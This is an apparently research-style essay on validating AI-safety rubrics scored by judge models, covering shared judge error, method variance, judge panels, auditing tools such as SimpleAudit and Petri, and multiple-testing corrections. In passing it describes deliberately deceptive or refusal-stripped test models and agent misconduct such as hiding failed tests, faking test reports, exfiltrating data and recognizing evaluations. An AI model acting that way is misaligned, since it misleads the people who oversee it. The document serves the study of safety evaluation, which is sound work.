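Here σₜ² is the sampling variance that a single transcript and scenario contribute, and σ꜀² is the variance that remains with unlimited data. In the example they are about 2,800 and 49. If setting up a prompted condition costs as much as 10 transcripts, the team should collect about 24 transcripts from each. If a trained condition costs as much as 1,000 transcripts, it should collect about 240 from each. The formula ignores the extra degrees of freedom from new conditions, so a team with very few conditions should lean toward adding more.

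*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) measures uncertainty in language-model results both by resampling test data and by creating new instances of the model. It notes that resampling may require far fewer resources, but uses both methods because they capture different sources of variation. Limited resources restricted *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) to one training run per condition, so it presents its comparisons as descriptive and calls for at least five runs with different seeds before anyone draws firm conclusions.

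A large dataset can still include too few systems to estimate precisely how much they vary. Anand (2026) analyzed 350,000 judgments of language models' answers in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. That was enough to estimate the smallest detectable difference between two systems to within about 7%. But each main set of questions covered only 42 systems, and the interval for how much systems varied was wider than the estimate itself.

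More data also can't remove errors that repeat, such as a metric consistently overrating a certain system. Wei and Jia measured how often automatic metrics chose the worse of two systems. BERTScore chose the worse translation system in 10.2% of pairs, and Wei and Jia estimate that it would still do so in 8.6% with unlimited translations and error-free human labels. For summaries, ROUGE's error rate would fall only from 29.6% to 29.4%.

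A team that does collect more transcripts should check that they are new. When Anand asked judges to score the same answers again, the service relaying the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time. The judges would have appeared perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked the response identifiers.

### What a small study can establish

A team may have good reasons to run only a few conditions, such as the cost of training. Hurlbert accepted experiments with a single unit per treatment when researchers expect a very large effect, need only a rough estimate, or can't afford replication. He objected to significance tests that make such experiments look more rigorous than they are. In a later article, he added that valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments.

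Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that concern about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, experimental controls and statistical independence. Part of the argument is against the complaint that experiments often sample from a narrower range than their hypotheses cover. That complaint is hard to dismiss for a safety rubric, because the team wants to apply its result to models it never sampled. The team can legitimately answer it by narrowing the hypothesis.

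Suppose the first misbehaving model is the first ordinary model with a prompt added, and the team assigned conversation openings to the two versions at random. The transcripts are then proper experimental units for the narrow question of whether this prompt lowers this model's rubric score. The scores differ by 30 points, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 38. Two conditions are enough to show that the prompt, including its side effects, caused the drop.

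Replication can extend the claim beyond one prompt and one model. The team could make a deceptive version of each of six base models, using prompts by different authors, and compare each version with its original. If the deceptive version scores lower in all six pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. Hurlbert notes that six pairs is the minimum for this kind of test, and five would give 0.06. In Bloom's test of ten quirks, the scores moved in the intended direction for nine, which gives p = 0.02 by the same method if each quirk counts as one unit.

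With a result like that, the team could say that its rubric detects prompt-induced deception across several base models and authors. This is a causal finding, and it doesn't require 29 conditions. The team could also report the correlation of 0.93, with its interval, as a description of six models, without claiming anything about how the rubric will rank other models.

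## Keeping the scoring of the rubric apart from the scoring of behavior

More conditions make a correlation more precise, but they can't remove an error that affects both measures. Suppose the single judge in the running example is too generous toward apologetic, neatly formatted text. A model that writes that way will get a high rubric score and a high rate of "safe" behavior, whatever it did with its tools.

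### How shared error raises a correlation

Write the rubric score X and the behavior score Y as true signal plus judge error:

X = Tₓ + J

Y = Tᵧ + J

Tₓ is what the rubric should measure in the conversations, Tᵧ is how safely the model really acted, and J is the judge's error about that model. If J is unrelated to the true signals, the covariance of the two scores is

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Tₓ, Tᵧ) + Var(J)

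The extra term is the variance of the error, which is never negative. If the two scores had unrelated errors, the products of those errors would average to zero.

When J makes up a share s of the variance in each score and the rest is true signal, a true correlation of ρ appears as

r = (1 − s)ρ + s

| True correlation | 10% shared error | 30% shared error | 50% shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
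| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

With 30% shared error, a rubric that predicts nothing appears to have a correlation of 0.30, and one with a true correlation of 0.30 appears to have 0.51. The team's 0.93 could come from a true correlation of 0.90 with 30% shared error or 0.65 with 80% shared error, and the team can't tell which from the correlation alone.

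The share also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3 rubric points (a variance of 9). Scores across the six conditions have a variance of about 400, so the errors make up only 2% of it and hardly matter. Across deployed models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 25 and the same errors make up 36% of it. If the outcome scores have a similar makeup, a worthless rubric would show a correlation of 0.36 on deployed models. Widely spaced conditions can therefore hide a judge problem that becomes serious on deployed models.

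Shared causes can also lower a correlation. A judge might reward long explanations in conversations but treat them as stalling in agentic scenarios. A model that tends to write long explanations would then score higher in conversations and lower in agentic scenarios.

### How the same error gets into both scores

Scoring one transcript twice, once on the rubric and once for the outcome, is the most direct method, but it lets the same errors affect both scores. If the judge misreads a tool call, both scores can be wrong. Chance variation also affects both, since a model that happened to behave well in that transcript will look good on each measure. If the judge gives both scores in one session, it can also adjust its second answer to fit its first. The team in the example avoided this problem by using separate conversations and scenarios.

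Separate transcripts don't help if the judge can infer the condition. A transcript might contain the system prompt, a slogan from it, or training documents that the model leaked. A judge that infers that a model is meant to misbehave can mark it down in every transcript. Hiding the system prompt from the judge, as Bloom did, removes only the most obvious clue.

A judge may also score style instead of conduct. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a program that read only surface form could reproduce five public sets of labels. It matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot comparisons. Guessing between two answers would match about half. Style carries over from conversations to agentic scenarios much more readily than any particular mistake does, so style is a likely source of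 shared error even in a blinded study with separate transcripts.

Two different judge models can make the same errors, so replacing the judge for one of the two scores removes only the errors unique to the first judge.

### Common method variance

Psychologists studied this problem in questionnaires long before anyone used language models as judges. An employee who rates both a manager's supportiveness and their own helpfulness may rate both highly because they are in a good mood. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, define common method variance as variance that comes from the way of measuring and not from the thing measured. They use a more general version of the formula above:

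r = ρ√(tₓtᵧ) + c√(mₓmᵧ)

Here tₓ and tᵧ are the shares of true signal in the two scores, mₓ and mᵧ are the shares of method error, and c is the correlation between the two method errors. The rest of each score is random error. If a single judge makes identical errors in both scores, c is 1.

They put averages from an analysis of 70 datasets into the formula. For two typical attitude questionnaires, a true correlation of 0 would appear as 0.23 because of shared method error. A perfect correlation would appear as only 0.52, because random and method error reduce the share of true signal in the scores.

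A later review, *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024), averaged seven analyses of this kind and attributed 24% of the variance in measures to method. Across 59 meta-analyses, correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as high when one person rated both variables as when different people did, depending on whether the variables were positive or negative traits. Measuring the two variables at different times made much less difference. Some of the gap between same-rater and different-rater correlations may be genuine, since people can know things about their own work that a colleague can't see.

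In *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, Bozionelos and Simmering (2022) argue that the danger is exaggerated. They reviewed 1,710 studies in six journals and found that statistical tests for method bias rarely detected a serious distortion. They also argue that random error lowers correlations, which offsets most of the inflation. In a simulation they cite, questionnaires of typical reliability gave inflated results only when method variance exceeded 60% of the total, more than any review has found.

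Statistical tests for method variance are unreliable, so they provide only weak evidence. The most popular, Harman's single-factor test, looks for a single factor that explains most of the variance in all the items, so it can miss substantial bias. Podsakoff and colleagues strongly advise against it. In a simulation they cite, a more elaborate test was right only about 41% of the time about whether method variance was present.

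Averaging over the transcripts in a designed condition removes the random error but leaves the shared error, so the argument about random error mostly fails here, though it is the better argument. Suppose that, for both the rubric scores and the outcome scores, the variance between conditions is 400, of which 30% is judge error, and the variance between single transcripts within a condition is 900. With one transcript per condition, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.16, so random error would more than offset the inflation from shared error. With 100 transcripts per condition, it would appear as 0.50, so collecting more transcripts makes the inflation worse.

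### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations, so that researchers can see method variance directly. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as an example of different methods.

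Suppose two judges, A and B, each score two rubric criteria: whether a model admits mistakes and whether it asks before taking risky actions. The correlations, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Mistakes, judge A | Asking, judge A | Mistakes, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, judge A | 0.70 | | |
| Mistakes, judge B | 0.55 | 0.35 | |
| Asking, judge B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The two judges' scores for the same criterion correlate at 0.55, which is evidence that they measure something in common. But scores for different criteria correlate at 0.70 when they come from the same judge. The matrix therefore fails one of Campbell and Fiske's main requirements, that the first correlation be higher than the second. The halo effect, in which a judge's general impression influences scores across criteria, could produce this pattern.

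When different judges score different criteria, the correlation falls to 0.35. The remaining correlation may exist because admitting mistakes and asking permission really go together, or because both judges have the same bias. The matrix can't separate these explanations unless the methods are truly different, and two language models with the same instructions are nearly the same method. Scoring by people or by a program would be a stronger second method.

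A validation study can use the same logic, with the rubric score and the behavioral outcome in place of the two traits. The team hopes these two will correlate, so a high correlation is a warning sign only if it is much higher when the same judge supplies both scores than when different judges do.

### A questionnaire that agreed with judges but not people

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked whether models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior, and compared judges and people as sources of the outcome. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers grouped into five factors.

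Contreras measured behavior by giving every model 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on the same five factors, but no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. 151 people also gave 906 ratings of a subset of 300 replies.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
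|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Responsiveness covers how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. The questionnaire was a poor measure of it according to the human ratings, but would have seemed fairly good if Contreras had used only judges.

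Checking the judges against people first would not have prevented this mistake. The judges correlated with people at 0.59, which many researchers would accept, and the questionnaire correlated with the judges at 0.53. Given only those two figures, the correlation between the questionnaire and people could still be as low as −0.37, because the questionnaire may match a different part of the judges' scores than human opinion does.

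Contreras tested the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 with Steiger's test, which compares two correlations from the same sample that share one variable. The test converts both correlations to Fisher's z and divides their difference by its standard error, which accounts for the agreement between judges and people. The difference was about two standard errors (z = −2.03, p = 0.042).

That is weak evidence. Of the five factors, responsiveness had the largest gap in the judges' favor, and Contreras did not correct for choosing among them. Multiplying the p-value by five, a standard correction, gives 0.21. For boldness and verbosity, self-reports matched people better than the judges did. The 25 models also include families from the same developer, so they amount to fewer than 25 independent cases.

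The human scores were noisier too, because people rated far fewer replies. Correcting for unreliability raises the human correlation for responsiveness from 0.18 to 0.26, which closes only a small part of the gap.

Contreras also checked whether one underlying trait could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, the correlation between self-reports and people's scores should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or 0.32 before rounding. The observed correlation was 0.18, which is 0.14 lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.36 below that minimum to 0.07 above it. Judges and self-reports may therefore share something that people don't respond to, but sampling error could also explain the gap.

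The correlation between self-reports and judges for responsiveness rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so style did not explain the link in any simple way. Style did clearly influence the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A team that controls for length and formatting can still have shared error of some other kind.

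### Errors that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether judges from different developers make different mistakes, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Some of this agreement is natural, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. The cause hardly matters for a validation study, because a mistake shared by the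 judge scoring the rubric and the judge scoring behavior still affects both scores.

Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference. On the first leaderboard, it added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate after allowing for accuracy, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. Choosing two strong judges from different companies is still sensible, but it may remove only a small part of the shared error.

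Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges of the others. When a judge gets a question wrong, it marks the same wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often most for models from their own developer. They underestimated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong. These errors vary with the model being scored, so adjusting every score by the same amount can't remove them.

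### Estimating shared error from a panel

In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (September 2026), Sunkavalli proposed a way to measure the error that judges share with a reference set, such as a collection of human labels. Researchers often assume that the reference set is free of the judges' biases. Sunkavalli's method checks this assumption using at least two judges and two reference sets.

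The method assumes that each judge's score is the true quality, plus one error common to all judges, plus an independent error of its own. Each reference set contains the true quality, some multiple of the common error, and its own independent error. The variance of true quality is then

σ² = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

where K is the covariance between two judges, P is the covariance between the two reference sets, and M₁ and M₂ are the covariances of the judges' average score with each reference set.

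Suppose K is 1.0, P is 0.6, M₁ is 0.6 and M₂ is 0.8. The formula gives 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. Of the 1.0 that the judges have in common, 0.6 is therefore true quality and 0.4 is shared error. The first reference set's covariance with the judges is also 0.6, which true quality fully accounts for, so that set is free of the judges' shared error. The second set's covariance with the judges is 0.2 higher, so that set is contaminated by the error.

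The method's weak point is its assumption of a single common error. If the judges also share a second error that is absent from the reference sets, the method can make a contaminated reference set look cleaner than it is. Giving every judge the same prompt template can create such an error, and no statistic calculated within the panel can detect it. Sunkavalli says researchers should not use the estimator on such panels, whatever the diagnostic tests show. If the judges and reference sets all use short ordered scales, such as 1 to 5, researchers also cannot estimate the contamination, however many reference sets they have.

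Sunkavalli examined two real panels, one of three people rating 431 stories and one of six judge models from six providers scoring 499 answers. Neither passed the preliminary test of the method's assumptions. For the six models, Sunkavalli built artificial reference sets whose errors correlated with the judges' errors at 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Applying the method despite the failed test gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. For now, the method is more useful for showing what researchers would need to assume than for correcting a validity coefficient.

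### SimpleAudit and the division of variance

Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit to compare the safety of models. An auditor model plays the user and probes a target model, and a judge model then rates how severe any failure was. The score could reflect any of the three models, so they required evidence that it depends mainly on the target.

The validation began with a known-groups test on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, each in its normal version and in a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse. Every combination of target, auditor and judge went through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times. With the largest local model as both auditor and judge, AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes, meaning that a normal run almost always scored above an altered one. When the auditor and judge were each one of the two largest local models, AUROC was never below 0.89.

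Next, they split the variation in scores among the three roles. They used partial η², which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | Partial η² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.62 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.34 |

These figures add up to more than 1 because each leaves out the variation due to the other two factors. The target accounts for roughly 39% of the total variation, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, with 36% unexplained. The target therefore mattered most, but it accounts for less than half of the total. Pooling normal and altered models could have inflated the target's share, but Gautam and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed each kind separately.

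The judge's share measures how much the judges differ from one another. If every judge overrated the same target, the analysis would attribute that error to the target. This is a real possibility because the local judges, auditors and targets were all versions of Qwen3.5. With GPT-5 added as an auditor and judge, the judge's share fell to 0.18 and the auditor's rose to 0.39. GPT-5 probed so hard that even the normal models scored poorly, which nearly erased the differences between them.

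The same analysis worked for Petri. Its "concerning" dimension separated normal from altered models with an AUROC above 0.99. Some other dimensions failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or never registered anything.

Gautam and colleagues recommend using one model as both auditor and judge by default. This saves compute, and they expect most differences in judges' severity to cancel out when a researcher compares two targets. Severity cancels out if it is the same for both targets, but a judge's preference for one target's style still biases the comparison. A validation study should therefore test this default against other judges before adopting it.

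They caution that removing refusals creates only one kind of unsafe model, so the contrast provides no evidence about deception or other misconduct. The tool also has no protection against models that recognize a test. A good score does not certify that a model is safe, complies with the law or avoids every hazard. They suggest comparing the scores with human judgments and running the same checks on deliberately bad scoring tools to see whether the checks reject them. The second test would be especially useful because a tool that measured only style might also separate the two kinds of model and give stable scores.

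### Separating the two scores

The best protection is an outcome that no judge model scores. In agentic scenarios, a program can often check what happened: whether the agent deleted a protected file, sent data to an outside address or reported a test it never ran. The team needs to write the program's rules before seeing any rubric scores. A program makes mistakes too, but a polite tone doesn't affect its results, so its mistakes are less likely to match the judge's.

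When an outcome needs interpretation, such as whether an agent misled its user, people should score it without seeing the rubric scores. If they can't score every case, they should score at least a random sample from every condition. These raters may still share some of the judge's preferences, as the human votes in MT-Bench suggest. Style can influence them less if they see the tool calls and the final state of the files, but not the agent's own summary.

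To blind the scoring, the team should delete the system prompt, replace model names with random codes, mix the conditions in every batch, and score each transcript in a new session. It should also remove quoted instructions and leaked training documents, using the same rule for every condition.

To test the blinding, the team can give all six models routine requests, such as converting a recipe to metric units, and have people confirm that nothing unsafe happened. A judge shouldn't be able to identify the condition from those transcripts more than one time in six, and the rubric scores should be about equal. If the misbehaving models still score lower, the judge is reacting to something other than unsafe conduct.

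The rubric and the behavior should be scored on separate transcripts, with different tasks and topics. Organizational psychologists do something similar when they randomly split a work team and ask one half about their manager and the other half about the team's performance. Using separate transcripts removes errors tied to a particular transcript, but not errors about the model's general style.

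Whenever scoring requires a judge model, the team should use judges from different developers and write their instructions separately. If only the model changes, the judges' instructions still share wording.

### Comparing same-judge and cross-judge correlations

In a crossed design, every judge scores both the conversations and the scenarios. The team can then compare correlations where one judge gave both scores with correlations where two judges gave one each. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used crossed judging to check whether 16 models followed their developers' published guidelines. Three judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored every model. Scores from a developer's own judge were not very different from the average of all three, which is some evidence against strong favoritism.

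In the running example, suppose the team adds a second judge from another developer and a program that checks the scenario logs for unsafe actions. It finds these correlations across the six conditions:

| Who scored the rubric | Outcome scored by judge A | Outcome scored by judge B | Outcome scored by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Same-judge correlations average 0.93 and cross-judge correlations average 0.78. The difference of 0.15 estimates how much errors specific to one judge add to the same-judge correlations. Without a program, the team might conclude that 0.78 was the true correlation.

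The program shows that it isn't. The judges' outcome scores correlate with the program's at 0.70. If the program makes no errors, the square of this figure, 0.49, is the share of true signal in the judges' outcome scores. Assume that the rubric scores contain the same share, and that averaging has removed nearly all random error. The correlation between rubric and program is then 0.70 times the true correlation. Since it averages 0.60, the true correlation is about 0.86. The same-judge correlation breaks down as follows:

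| Source | Contribution to the 0.93 |
|---|---|
| True relation (0.49 × 0.86) | 0.42 |
| Error that both judges share | 0.36 |
| Error peculiar to one judge | 0.15 |

More than half of the 0.93 is judge error, and changing judges revealed less than a third of that error. For a developer who wants to predict how a model will act from a judge's rubric score alone, the relevant figure is 0.60. The 0.86 is an estimate of how well the rubric might work with a perfect judge.

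Six conditions are too few to be confident in this breakdown. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.60 runs from −0.41 to 0.95. Steiger's test gives a p-value of about 0.26 for the drop from 0.93 to 0.78 and about 0.12 for the drop to 0.60. If the correlations stayed the same, the team would need about 22 conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop to 0.78.

A quicker check is to compare the judge with the program one scenario at a time. Judge A rated 90 of the 100 scenarios from the second careful model safe. If the program rated only 78 safe, the team can read the scenarios on which the two disagree. The judge may have accepted a reassuring summary of an unsafe action, or the program may have flagged something harmless or missed unsafe conduct that the judge caught. A low correlation with the program is evidence of judge error only if the program's verdicts are correct.

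### Why agreement between judges is not enough

In the example, judges A and B agree closely, with a correlation of 0.85 between their scores for the same material. Of that 0.85, 0.49 is true signal and 0.36 is shared error. Error therefore makes up 51% of the variance, rather than the 15% a reader might infer from the correlation. Agreement between two judges can't show how much of what they have in common is correct.

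Running the same judge again is even less informative. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Two judges in commercial use had repeat reliability above 0.95 but were severely biased toward answers in a particular position.

Adding judges helps less than it seems because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. Applying the design effect from the previous section gives 1 + 8 × 0.39, or about 4.1, so the nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. All nine were right on 290 items, so when the judges were all right or all wrong together, they were wrong 15% of the time.

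The wording of a rubric can also mislead every judge at once. Under one of the OpenAI guidelines that Ahmed and colleagues tested, models should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved the person. They were following the text, so another judge given the same text would probably have reached the same verdict.

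Many teams have people review only the transcripts on which the judges disagree, so they miss errors that all the judges make. The team should also have people read a random sample of unanimous verdicts, such as ten scenarios from each of the six conditions. If they find no mistakes in these 60, the error rate among unanimous verdicts is probably below about 5%. If they find several mistakes and most favor the careful models, the judges' errors vary with the condition, and the team should rescore the outcome before reporting any correlation.

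## Testing many rubric criteria at once

Scoring the outcome with a program would remove one source of false correlation from the running example, but the team would still have to interpret its 12 separate tests, one for each rubric criterion. Seven of them were significant at the 0.05 level. Criteria that predict nothing can produce an impressive result at each step if the team keeps those seven, drops the other five and reports that the shorter rubric predicts safe behavior even better.

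### How often useless criteria pass

A test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real relation. If all 12 criteria were useless and unrelated to one another, the probability that none would pass is 0.95¹², or 0.54, so at least one would pass in 46% of studies. If the team tested each criterion against five outcomes, such as deception and destructive tool use, it would run 60 tests and get three false positives on average.

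Chance correlations are also large when there are few conditions. With six conditions and normally distributed scores, the p-value has a simple formula:

p = 1 − 1.5|r| + 0.5|r|³

From this formula, the best of 12 useless, unrelated criteria has a correlation of 0.80 or stronger in half of all studies.

Seven significant results out of 12 would be strong evidence for the rubric if the criteria were unrelated, because useless criteria would then produce seven or more by chance in only about one study in two million. But if the criteria always rose and fell together, the 12 tests would amount to one test, and useless criteria would pass all 12 by chance in 5% of studies.

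### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this probability at or below 5% by dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 12 criteria, each p-value must be at most 0.0042, which requires a correlation of about 0.947 when there are six conditions. The team's headline correlation of 0.93 would therefore not be significant if it were for one of the 12 criteria. With 60 tests, the required correlation is 0.976.

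Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer criteria significant. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/12. If it is at or below that threshold, the team compares the second with 0.05/11, the third with 0.05/10, and so on. The team stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that criterion and all remaining ones as not significant.

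Suppose the team's eight strongest criteria have the following correlations with safe behavior. The other four range from 0.66 down to 0.21. The last two columns give the largest p-value each method allows at that rank.

| Rank | Correlation | p-value | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.0053 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.0118 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
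| 4 | 0.89 | 0.0175 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.0207 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.0321 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.0409 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.0926 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |

Only the first criterion passes Holm's method, because the second has a p-value of 0.0053 and needed 0.0045. Bonferroni gives the same answer here.

### The false discovery rate

Limiting the risk of even one false positive to 5% is a strict standard for a team that only wants a list of promising criteria. In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher calls significant.

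Their procedure also starts with the sorted p-values. The team compares the p-value at each rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k/12 and finds the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit. Every criterion up to that rank passes. In the table, the fifth criterion is the last to meet its limit, by 0.0001. The fourth p-value is above its own limit, but that criterion passes because the fifth does. If the fifth p-value had been 0.021, only the first three criteria would have passed.

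The 5% false discovery rate is an average over many studies, and when criteria overlap, the proportion in a single study can be far from 5%. If 12 useless criteria always moved together, 95% of studies would report no false discoveries and the other 5% would report 12. The procedure controls this rate when tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. Criteria that tend to move in opposite directions, such as "asks before acting" and "finishes without interrupting the user", can violate that condition.

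### Shuffling whole conditions

Bonferroni and Holm hold for any pattern of overlap, and they pay for this by being too strict when criteria overlap heavily. A permutation test on the largest correlation measures the overlap from the data. The team would carry it out as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation of each criterion with safe behavior, and note the strongest one, ignoring its sign.
2. Keep the 12 scores of each condition together, and reassign the six rates of safe behavior to the conditions in a different order.
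3. Recalculate all 12 correlations and note the strongest.
4. Repeat for all 720 possible orders.
5. Count the share of orders, including the original, in which the strongest correlation is at least as strong as the observed one.

Shuffling keeps each condition's scores together, so criteria that overlap in the real data also overlap in every shuffled version. The correlation needed to pass would be about 0.81 if the 12 criteria were copies of one another, as in a single test, and about 0.95 if they were unrelated. Suppose the strongest correlation reaches 0.96 in 9 of the 720 orders, and the top 5% of orders start at 0.92. The first criterion then has a corrected p-value of 0.0125, and the second also passes.

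In a permutation test, the team has to shuffle whole conditions, because transcripts within a condition are not independent. The test assumes that every order of the six conditions would be equally likely if the criteria were useless. This is doubtful when pairs of models share a prompt author or training recipe, and shuffling whole families of related models instead leaves too few possible orders to reach significance.

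With five outcomes, the team would shuffle each condition's five rates as a block and note the strongest of the 60 correlations.

The methods give different counts because they answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Criteria that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Is this criterion related to safe behavior, if it was the only one the team planned to test? | 7 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Which criteria deserve a follow-up study, if a few on the list may be false? | 5 |
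| Permutation of the largest correlation | Which criteria can the team name with a 5% risk of any false positive, given their overlap? | 2 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | Which criteria can the team name at that risk, whatever their overlap? | 1 |

All four methods correct only for chance. If the first criterion were admitting mistakes, and the team had forbidden that in its own prompt, the criterion would pass even the strictest correction.

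### Why criteria pass together

Scores on different criteria can correlate for two reasons. Some criteria describe behaviors that occur together, since a model that hides a failed test will probably also exaggerate its results. Others correlate because of the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of a response influences the score on each criterion.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports extreme overlap between criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judge models, all since superseded, compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Better models may well be both more correct and more complete, but it is hard to see why they should be more concise and safer to almost exactly the same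 degree.

One remedy for a halo effect is to score each criterion separately. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the scores changed substantially but the ranking of the models did not. They also tested how well the five scores explained each judge's overall verdict. The unexplained share ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. A judge's criterion scores can therefore be nearly interchangeable and still fail to explain its verdict.

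Scores from human graders also overlap across criteria. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former consultants grade 210 responses from three AI research agents. An experienced consultant had already cut the rubric to five criteria to avoid overlap. Correlations between the criteria still ranged from 0.45 (accurate data and usable format) to 0.74 (accurate data and correct execution), with a mean of about 0.60.

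Asthana and colleagues infer from this mean that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities. Their correlations also show a dominant general quality, since the plain average of the five scores accounts for 68% of the total variance if all five have the same spread. One expert scored all five criteria for each response, so a halo effect may explain some of that. But correlated criteria can still carry separate information, and some responses failed the benchmark's acceptance rule because of a single criterion.

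Correlations can't distinguish a halo effect from real overlap between criteria, so it helps to change whether an answer meets one criterion and see if its scores on the others change. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers to 105 health questions, each with its own expert-written checklist. A language model made the smallest edit that would switch one criterion from pass to fail or from fail to pass, without seeing the rest of the checklist, and a judge then rescored the answer. Making a passed criterion fail made at least one other fail too in 53% of cases, and making a failed criterion pass made at least one other pass too in 29%.

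When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to fail every criterion on a checklist written by a language model, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the criteria they had previously passed on the expert checklist. When they edited answers to pass every model-written criterion, the answers passed at most 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. Criteria that easily fail together may therefore improve separately. If so, a study that creates its contrast mainly by making models worse will make the criteria look more alike than they would among models that developers are trying to improve.

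Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, checked how precisely judges locate a fault. They edited correct answers to break exactly one criterion, then had two judges assess each criterion independently. One judge flagged only the broken criterion in 27% of cases, and the other in 34%. Adding each criterion's broader category raised the figures to 31% and 37%.

This measure is demanding because one wrong verdict anywhere on the checklist counts as a failure. A judge that was right 88% of the time on each of ten criteria would get all ten right only 28% of the time. Failures also include faults the judge missed altogether, so the result does not measure halo directly. But a team that wants to say which criterion predicts behavior needs a judge that can identify which criterion a model violated.

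The team can run the same kind of test on its own rubric. It could edit each of 20 transcripts in 12 ways and have people check whether each edit changed only the intended conduct. Suppose removing an apology for a mistake also lowers the score for asking permission. If people found that only the apology changed, the judge is letting one criterion affect its score on another. If they found that the edit changed both kinds of conduct, the criteria do overlap, and the team might merge them.

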